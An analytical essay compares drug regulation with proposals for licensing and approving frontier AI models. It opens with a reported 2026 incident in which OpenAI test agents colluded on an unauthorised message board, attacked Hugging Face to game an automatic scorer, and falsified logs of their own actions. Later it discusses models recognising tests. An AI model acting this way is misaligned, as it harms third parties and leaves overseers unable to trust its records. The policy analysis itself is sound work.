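The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, over which California sued OpenAI, began as an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test used tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation from one another. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research later investigated. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt,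 2026) that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

The agents seem to have acted mainly to improve their scores. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They attacked Hugging Face chiefly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because it might help the others.

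At least a fifth of the agents whose records the investigators studied also showed a clear interest in tampering with the logs of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. The FDA inspects drug companies' trial records because staff might falsify them, but in this case the product under test had altered the records.

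This evidence about approval is weaker than it may appear. In every case the investigators saw, the agents that reasoned about altering transcripts were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and none mentioned fooling people. The impossible tasks also gave them an unusual reason to cheat. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, focused on one week of events, and let the company redact confidential material, though they say they noted any important redactions.

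The incident weakens the case for a single decision before release. The harm occurred during testing, and one of the models involved was not on sale. A regulator that first examined that model when OpenAI applied to release it would have been too late. *Certified Safe* describes a system that requires permission before training and imposes security rules throughout. This fits the problem better, although authorisation would have helped only if the rules had also covered how the company isolated its agents. Any regulator that relies on a developer's transcripts would also need to know how the developer protects them from the model.

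### Safety cases

If a clean test record proves so little, a developer needs another way to argue for release. One candidate is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The nuclear and rail industries have used them for decades. The developer states an overall claim, breaks it into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. A reader can then see which assumption the conclusion depends on and challenge it.

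Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues described the main kinds of safety argument in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer may argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it would prevent one, or that it would behave well even if it could cause one. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of AI advisers that people already have reason to trust. The experiments on test recognition most weaken the argument from good behaviour, since a model could behave well only while it is being tested. They weaken an argument from controls less, because the developer can assume that the model will misbehave and ask whether anything would stop it.

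*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help people deliberately cause serious harm. The developer hires testers to get past the safeguards and records how much effort they need. It then uses a mathematical model to estimate how many would-be attackers would give up and how much risk remains. After release, the developer keeps looking for easier ways past the safeguards. If one appears, the risk estimate rises, and the developer must respond before the risk passes an agreed limit.

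This copes better with attackers than the rule of three does, because the developer claims that getting through takes enough effort to deter most people, not that nobody ever will, and commits to act if it becomes easier. If Anthropic and the government had agreed on such a case before June, officials could have asked how much Amazon's finding reduced the effort an attack takes and whether that took the risk over the limit, though the two sides would still have needed to agree on the limit.

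The imaginary developer also has to guess how many people would attempt an attack and how persistent they would be. An optimistic guess could make almost any safeguard look sufficient, and companies have an incentive to guess optimistically because they write their own safety cases. The FDA has a simpler task when it reviews a new drug, because the law specifies the kind of study a firm must supply. No such rule yet exists for safety cases. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) makes a similar objection to proposals that companies evaluate internal models before using them to build the next ones. He asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough.

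### Delay and capture

Opponents argue that approval would do more harm than the accidents it would prevent. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, call an "FDA for algorithms" a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". Lorica would rather apply existing laws to the uses of AI in each industry. The Cato Institute also opposes approval.

Javorsky favours drug-style approval for AI, but she cites some of the best evidence against it. The number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell roughly eightyfold between 1950 and 2010. She attributes part of this fall to cautious officials. But the figure cannot measure how much approval contributed, because the decline began before the 1962 law and the easiest drugs to discover probably came first.

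Delay could be a bigger problem for AI than for drugs. A medicine that reaches the market a year late is usually still useful, whereas developers replace their best models within months. A review as long as the 180 days the FDA has for a drug would use up much of a model's commercial life. A delay would also keep new tools from defenders, as the suspension of Mythos 5 did, while attackers used whatever they could download from abroad.

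The cost of approval is easier to defend. Stein told Hendrix that a research group had estimated the cost of complying with Europe's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models at less than 2 percent. He acknowledged that those rules demand less than he was proposing, but companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can afford extensive testing. Smaller companies would find it harder. Dunlop suggested copying the European drug regulator, which has an office to help small companies and may reduce their fees.

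Critics also suspect that large companies want an approval system because it would keep competitors out. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that he favored creating an agency to license AI projects above a certain level of capability, and Microsoft also lobbied for licensing. A company that already has a department for dealing with regulators gains when every rival has to build one. That doesn't prove that the companies' motives are bad or that the safety argument is wrong.

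Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises, can also happen after the law has passed. The FDA gets an estimated 47 percent of its budget from company fees, and its reviewers often leave to lobby for the industry. In 2021 it approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although none of the 11 advisers who voted on the main question thought the study supported its effectiveness. Javorsky reports that a congressional investigation found the agency had worked more closely with the manufacturer than was appropriate.

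An AI regulator might start out close to the industry. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that companies and the administration could soon agree on a body modelled on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision and gets its funding from them. Such a body could hire people who understand the models and could change its tests quickly, but it would also depend on the companies for its money and much of its expertise.

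Outsiders could object to the approval of Aduhelm because the law specified what the manufacturer had to prove, and the FDA's advisers had voted in public on whether it had done so. Until there is a comparable standard for AI, a regulator could approve a model as a favour to its developer, and critics would have trouble showing that the decision was wrong.

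## Which medical ways of drawing the line carry over to AI

Without an agreed standard, outsiders cannot easily check a regulator's decision about an AI model. But history only partly supports the idea that patent medicines lasted so long because nobody could define real medicine, and that governments must define a safe AI system before they can do much about unsafe ones.

### Why quackery lasted

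Sales of patent medicines rose as the law improved, which counts against the missing definition as the main cause. Troesken estimates that Americans spent $12.69 a head on patent medicines in 1889, $26.07 in 1919 and $44.89 in 1939, adjusted for inflation. According to Young (1967), in *The Medical Messiahs*, many people expected the 1906 Food and Drugs Act to put an end to harmful remedies. Yet spending per head grew by 72 percent between 1919 and 1939, when prosecutors could use both that Act and the Sherley Amendment for nearly the whole period.

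Neither law made sellers prove that a medicine worked. The 1962 rule did, so the years after it are a better test. In *American Health Quackery*, Young judged that quackery was more extensive in the 1990s than in earlier, supposedly more naive times. Americans were richer by then and bought more of most things, so this does not show that the rule failed. The rule removed drugs such as Panalba, but it did not end the trade, partly because Congress and the FDA kept large groups of products outside it. Congress exempted supplements in 1994, although researchers had known for decades how to test a pill.

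Young put much of the blame for quackery on politics and salesmanship. *The foolmaster who fooled them* (Young, 1980) lists a vogue for self-help in health, increasingly skilful promotion, and joint pressure on politicians from different branches of unorthodox medicine. Kirkus Reviews, describing his later essays, adds Americans' belief in liberty and in a natural right to succeed. Someone who thinks adults should be free to treat themselves may oppose a test of medicines no matter how good it is.

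Advertising money also protected the trade. Two of its opponents estimated the sums involved. Adams estimated that the public spent about $75 million a year on patent medicines in 1905, and a medical society's president estimated that makers spent more than $40 million a year on newspaper advertising. If both were roughly right, more than half of what customers paid went to newspapers, which gave them good reason to oppose bills against the trade.

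Penalties such as Clark Stanley's $20 fine were too small to matter to a successful seller, and a better definition of medicine would not have raised them. Public attitudes may help explain the leniency. Publishers Weekly's *American Health Quackery* quotes Young's remark that most people still see quackery as "quaint, comical, and harmless". Some of it did fit that description, such as Silent George's Swamp Rabbit Milk, which was condensed milk in cans that the seller had painted gold.

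Patients also bought remedies out of hope. Albert Prescott, a chemistry professor whom Troesken quotes, compared the sick man trying one remedy after another to a desperate man who spends his last money on a lottery. Prescott thought such a patient bought "against his own judgement". A definition would have told the patient little he did not already suspect.

Troesken argues that progress in real medicine enlarged the market for quack remedies. Once doctors understood that germs cause disease, public health measures nearly wiped out typhoid and diphtheria in the United States. More people lived long enough to develop chronic illnesses, which most quack remedies promised to cure. Infections had also tended to kill patients before they could try many remedies. This is plausible, but incomes and advertising were growing at the same time, and the effects are hard to separate.

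The lack of a test mattered in court. Judges protected the magnetic healers in 1902, and worried about sellers' honest mistakes in 1911, because they saw no reliable way to tell a false claim from an opinion. The lack of a test also made quackery hard to count. Popular Science Monthly (1905) printed an estimate that New York City had 20,000 quacks and 6,000 regular practitioners, made by a lawyer whom the county medical society had hired to expose medical frauds. The estimate depends heavily on whom he called a quack.

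The missing test helps explain why sellers with some honest medical support were hard to prosecute. It explains much less about the size of the trade, or about men like Peruna's owner, who admitted to a journalist that almost no drug cures disease. Some of the other causes are also present in AI. For example, the fines in state laws on frontier models are small for a large developer, and a precise definition of safety would not raise them.

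### Why medicine did not need a general definition

The demarcation problem is the problem of separating science from pseudoscience. In *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, Laudan (1983) argued that philosophers should give it up. He wrote that a useful criterion must list conditions that every science meets and nothing else does, because necessary conditions alone can't establish that physics is a science, and sufficient conditions alone can't rule out astrology.

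Laudan then went through the best-known candidates. The philosopher Karl Popper had proposed that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be wrong. Laudan objected that this makes any crank's claim scientific if it can be tested, and he included the promoters of laetrile among his examples. Researchers can test whether laetrile shrinks tumours, so the claim that it does is scientific by Popper's criterion, even after it fails the test. Requiring claims to be well tested does not help, because that would exclude the untested ideas scientists often discuss and include some of what carpenters know. In Laudan's example, carpenters have good evidence that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint.

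He concluded that the activities people call science have no shared mark of reliability, and that the useful question is how good the evidence is for a particular claim. He thought most quackery amounts to believing what we wish were true rather than what there is "substantial evidence" for. Congress had used the same phrase in the 1962 drug law.

Bárdos and Tuboly (2025) write in *Science, Pseudoscience, and the Demarcation Problem* that Laudan's attack put the subject out of fashion for decades. The main reply is that Laudan asked for too sharp a line. Pigliucci, in *The Demarcation Problem*, agrees that no list of conditions will work, but says the same is true of the word "game". Solitaire has no winner, unlike most games, yet people learn the word from examples and use it without trouble. He suggests rating fields on the evidence behind them and on the soundness of their theory. Particle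 physics scores high on both and astrology low on both, with doubtful cases in between.

That is a sensible way to describe whole fields, but an official reviewing an application has to approve or reject it. The theory scale is also of limited use to her, because a drug can pass a trial before anyone knows how it works, and a plausible one such as secretin can fail.

Boudry (2013), in *Loki's Wager and Laudan's Error*, argues that Laudan confused two problems. One is telling science from philosophy or everyday reasoning, which is difficult and hardly matters. The other is telling science from its imitations, which does matter and requires only clear cases on both sides. In the Norse myth behind the title, the god Loki bets his head and loses, but he keeps it by insisting that the winners not touch his neck, since nobody can agree where the head ends and the neck begins. The lawyer in the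 1911 cancer-cure case argued similarly when he said that nobody had reconciled the rival schools of medicine. But doctors' disagreement about many remedies did not make it uncertain whether "Cancerine tablets" cured cancer.

Boudry agrees with Laudan that critics should examine the evidence for each claim, but he would also look at how its supporters treat bad results. They may make a bold claim and retreat to a weaker one when challenged. They may also have an excuse ready, like the parapsychologists who blame a failed experiment on the presence of sceptics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* treats such defences as the main difference between pseudoscience and ordinary error. An AI developer could similarly advertise a model as safe, then say after an accident that it had meant safe in normal use. A regulator can make this harder by having the developer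 write down, before the test, exactly what it claims and which result would count against it.

In *Demarcating, defining, and diagnosing pseudoscience*, Hansson (2025) draws the most useful distinction for regulators, between defining a category and judging whether a particular case belongs to it. Most people know what a bacterial disease is, but even a specialist may struggle to tell whether a particular patient has one. In the same way, philosophers can define pseudoscience, but only chemists can judge whether a disputed claim about chemistry is an example of it. Hansson thinks Popper and Laudan both missed this because they wanted a criterion they could apply without expert knowledge of the subject.

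American drug regulators became good at judging products without ever defining medicine. They assessed each product for a specific use, on a stated kind of evidence, and brought in 180 specialists to review the older drugs. The regulators could reject Panalba without deciding whether Upjohn was a quack or whether antibiotics in general were good medicine. *Pluralism and the Problems of Demarcation* recommends this kind of approach, in which different questions about where to draw the line get different answers.

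The American state laws on frontier models have the opposite weakness. California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk precisely, including the number of deaths, but none requires an official to determine whether a particular model poses such a risk.

### Six strategies compared

Medicine's ways of drawing the line depended on conditions that AI meets to very different degrees.

| Strategy | What decided its success in medicine | Does AI meet that condition? | AI case |
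|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Whether outsiders could check the contents and knew what they did | Partly: outsiders can test public models, but a description reveals little | State laws on frontier models |
| Punishing false claims | Whether the claim was specific enough to check | Yes for precise claims, seldom for "safe" | The states' suits against OpenAI |
| Proof of effectiveness for a stated use | A stated use and a fair comparison | Yes for narrow products, no for general-purpose models | The FDA's paper on medical devices |
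| Proof of safety before sale | A stable product, known harms and a proven benefit | Mostly no | The suspension of Claude Fable 5 |
| Licensing the practitioner | Agreed training, and a board that could punish | Few firms to watch, but no agreed standards | The White House Accord |
| Exemption by category | Whether the category matched the risk | Often no | Computing and revenue thresholds |

#### Disclosure

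Listing a medicine's ingredients helped because an ingredient such as acetanilid acts in much the same way whoever sells it. AI has no equivalent of the ingredient list. A developer could publish a model's size, training data and weights, and a reader still could not tell from these whether the model would help somebody attack a power station.

Test results and accident reports are therefore more useful than descriptions, especially if they are detailed enough for somebody else to repeat the work. Outsiders can also test a public model without the developer's help, much as the American Medical Association's chemists tested remedies they bought in shops. FAR.AI did this when it compared safeguards. But outsiders cannot buy a model that a company uses only internally, and the state laws mostly give them summaries that the developer wrote.

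Disclosure also carries a risk in AI that it seldom carried in medicine. When Adams revealed that Peruna was mostly alcohol and water, the news hurt its owner and helped nearly everybody else. A full account of how to get past a model's safeguards would help attackers too, so some of the evidence has to go to a regulator or a trusted tester first.

#### Punishing false claims

Prosecutors could convict Clark Stanley because a chemist could show that his snake oil was mineral oil. They had much less success against promises of a cure while courts treated such promises as opinions or required proof that the seller meant to deceive.

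Suing companies for deception carries over well to AI because AI companies make some checkable claims, such as OpenAI's assurances about sealed test environments. It also works without any definition of safe AI. But it covers only what companies choose to say, so a developer that promises nothing specific is hard to sue this way.

Disclosure rules can partly fill that gap. If a law requires every large developer to publish the same statistic, such as how many times it lost control of an agent, a company can no longer protect itself by staying vague, and a court has a specific claim to check.

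#### Proof of effectiveness for a stated use

A trial needs a claim to test, and a narrow AI product provides one. Software for finding broken bones on X-rays has a stated purpose, a known group of patients, and right answers that doctors can establish. The NOHARM study shows that researchers can also score open-ended advice on a patient's care, as long as they decide in advance which actions and omissions would be harmful.

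A general-purpose model comes with no such claim, so no trial could show that it "works". A good result in programming is weak evidence that its medical advice is good, and even a poor result in medicine would not show that the model should be taken off the market. Of the six strategies, this one transfers best to narrow products and worst to general ones.

For many uses, officials can examine the finished product instead of the underlying model, as the AI Now Institute recommended. Carpenter and Ezell warn that a company building on someone else's model may have less money and expertise than the model's developer, and no access to the developer's private information. The confidential files suggested by the FDA would help with the lack of access.

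Some dangers come from the general model itself, whatever anyone builds with it. Since the seller names no use, officials could name the harms. They would ask questions narrow enough to test, such as whether the model gives an amateur substantial help in growing a dangerous virus, rather than whether the model is safe. The specialists who reviewed older drugs in the 1960s also rated each claim separately. But manufacturers had written those claims, whereas AI officials would have to write their own list of harms and would miss any they had not thought of.

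#### Proof of safety before sale

The 1938 rule worked best against crude dangers such as the poison in Elixir Sulfanilamide. For subtler risks, the FDA relied on a stable product and a proven benefit to weigh against the harm, and frontier models mostly have neither. When officials stop a model without having published the level of risk they would accept, the result can be a dispute like the one over Claude Fable 5.

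Part of the strategy still carries over, because tests are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. If one tester gets past a model's safeguards in an afternoon, the safeguards are weak. Regulators could therefore require a set of basic tests, stop models that fail, and avoid calling the others safe. They would still have to decide how serious a failure must be to justify stopping a model, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about in June.

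A regulator's power to refuse a product also changes how companies behave before anyone uses the product. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator's standard is usually higher than their own. These companies also earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable firm wants a good reputation with the regulator when it submits its next one. AI developers depend at least as much on their newest models. But if the regulator has no clear standard, the same incentive may only lead them to build good relations with officials.

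#### Licensing the practitioner

Medical licensing kept out people with no training but never showed that a doctor's treatments worked. A profession that licenses its members needs agreed training, an examination, and a board that can bar them from practising.

AI has few enough leading companies that a government could license them, but nobody has settled what a competent company must do. The White House Accord has this gap, since its auditors are due before its standards. The FDA's idea of examining medical software like a doctor has a different problem, because one faulty update can give the same bad advice to everybody who uses the software, while a bad doctor harms only his own patients. The developer can at least correct the fault everywhere at once, which no medical school can do for its graduates.

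Licensing suits dangers that arise inside a company before it has a product to sell, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. An inspector could have asked how the company isolated its agents, who was watching them, and who could stop them. A laboratory could have poor answers to these questions even if every model it sold was harmless.

#### Exemption by category

Exemptions spare officials from examining thousands of low-risk products. The 1994 supplements law worked reasonably well for calcium tablets but badly for ephedra, because it treated both as supplements even though ephedra is a strong stimulant.

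AI law already has categories with the same fault. A general chatbot can fall outside the rules for medical devices even if people ask it about chest pain, and the American state laws exempt smaller companies from most duties however dangerous their models are. The European Commission's power to designate models below its computing threshold is a partial remedy.

Exemptions are also hard to withdraw. By the time the American College of Physicians asked Congress to require approval for supplements, trade associations were ready to defend a large market. A legislature that exempts a group of AI products while the market is small may struggle to repeal the exemption once many companies depend on it.

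### Harm to outsiders

Most of the harm from a bad medicine falls on the person who takes it, who can read a warning, stop taking it or complain to the seller. But if somebody uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, the harm falls on patients who may never have heard of the model. Competition between developers does not protect these patients, because customers have little reason to pay extra for safeguards that mainly benefit strangers, and criminals would prefer a model without safeguards.

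The best argument for exempting products is that adults may take risks with their own health. This argument is weaker for AI that can harm people other than its user. Someone who buys an untested herb mostly risks her own health, while someone who releases an untested AI agent onto the internet may be risking other people's savings. The argument still holds for a writing assistant whose mistakes its user can see and correct.

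The FDA's definition of safety is harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model than to a drug. When the agency decides whether a cancer drug's benefit is worth its risk, both usually fall on the same patient, who can still refuse the drug. With a general-purpose model, a programmer may get the benefit while a hospital bears the risk. Weighing the benefit against the risk can show whether society gains overall, but the hospital has not agreed to take that risk. This is a reason to demand stronger evidence about a model that can harm outsiders than about one that can harm only its user.

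### Faster and more frequent tests

AI has a large advantage over medicine because models can be tested much faster than drugs. Upjohn said that a proper trial of Panalba would take about two years. If a test conversation with a model takes one minute and a developer runs 1,000 at a time, the developer can finish 300,000 in five hours. If none fails, the rule of three puts the highest plausible failure rate at about 1 in 100,000 for conversations of that kind. A drug company could not recruit 300,000 patients that quickly, and it could not ethically give most of them something it suspected was poisonous.

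A tester can also make comparisons that are impossible with patients, by asking the same version of a model the same question with one word changed or a filter switched off, and seeing how the answer changes. Answers vary somewhat from run to run, so the tester has to repeat each variant many times, but this is inexpensive.

Frequent testing also suits a product that keeps changing. An AI developer can rerun its tests after every update, and a regulator can ask for the results, whereas a drug company cannot repeat its whole trial every month. An AI regulator would have less excuse for delays like those in the FDA's review of older drugs.

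Running 300,000 tests quickly does not fix a badly designed test or prevent a model from detecting that it is being tested. Some of the most important questions also require trials with people, which can take weeks or months. To learn whether a model helps amateurs grow a virus, researchers have to compare amateurs working in a laboratory with and without the model, using a harmless substitute for the virus. To learn whether a medical assistant improves care, they have to study doctors and patients using it. Developers may replace the model before the results are ready, and researchers would then have to judge how well those results apply to the new version.
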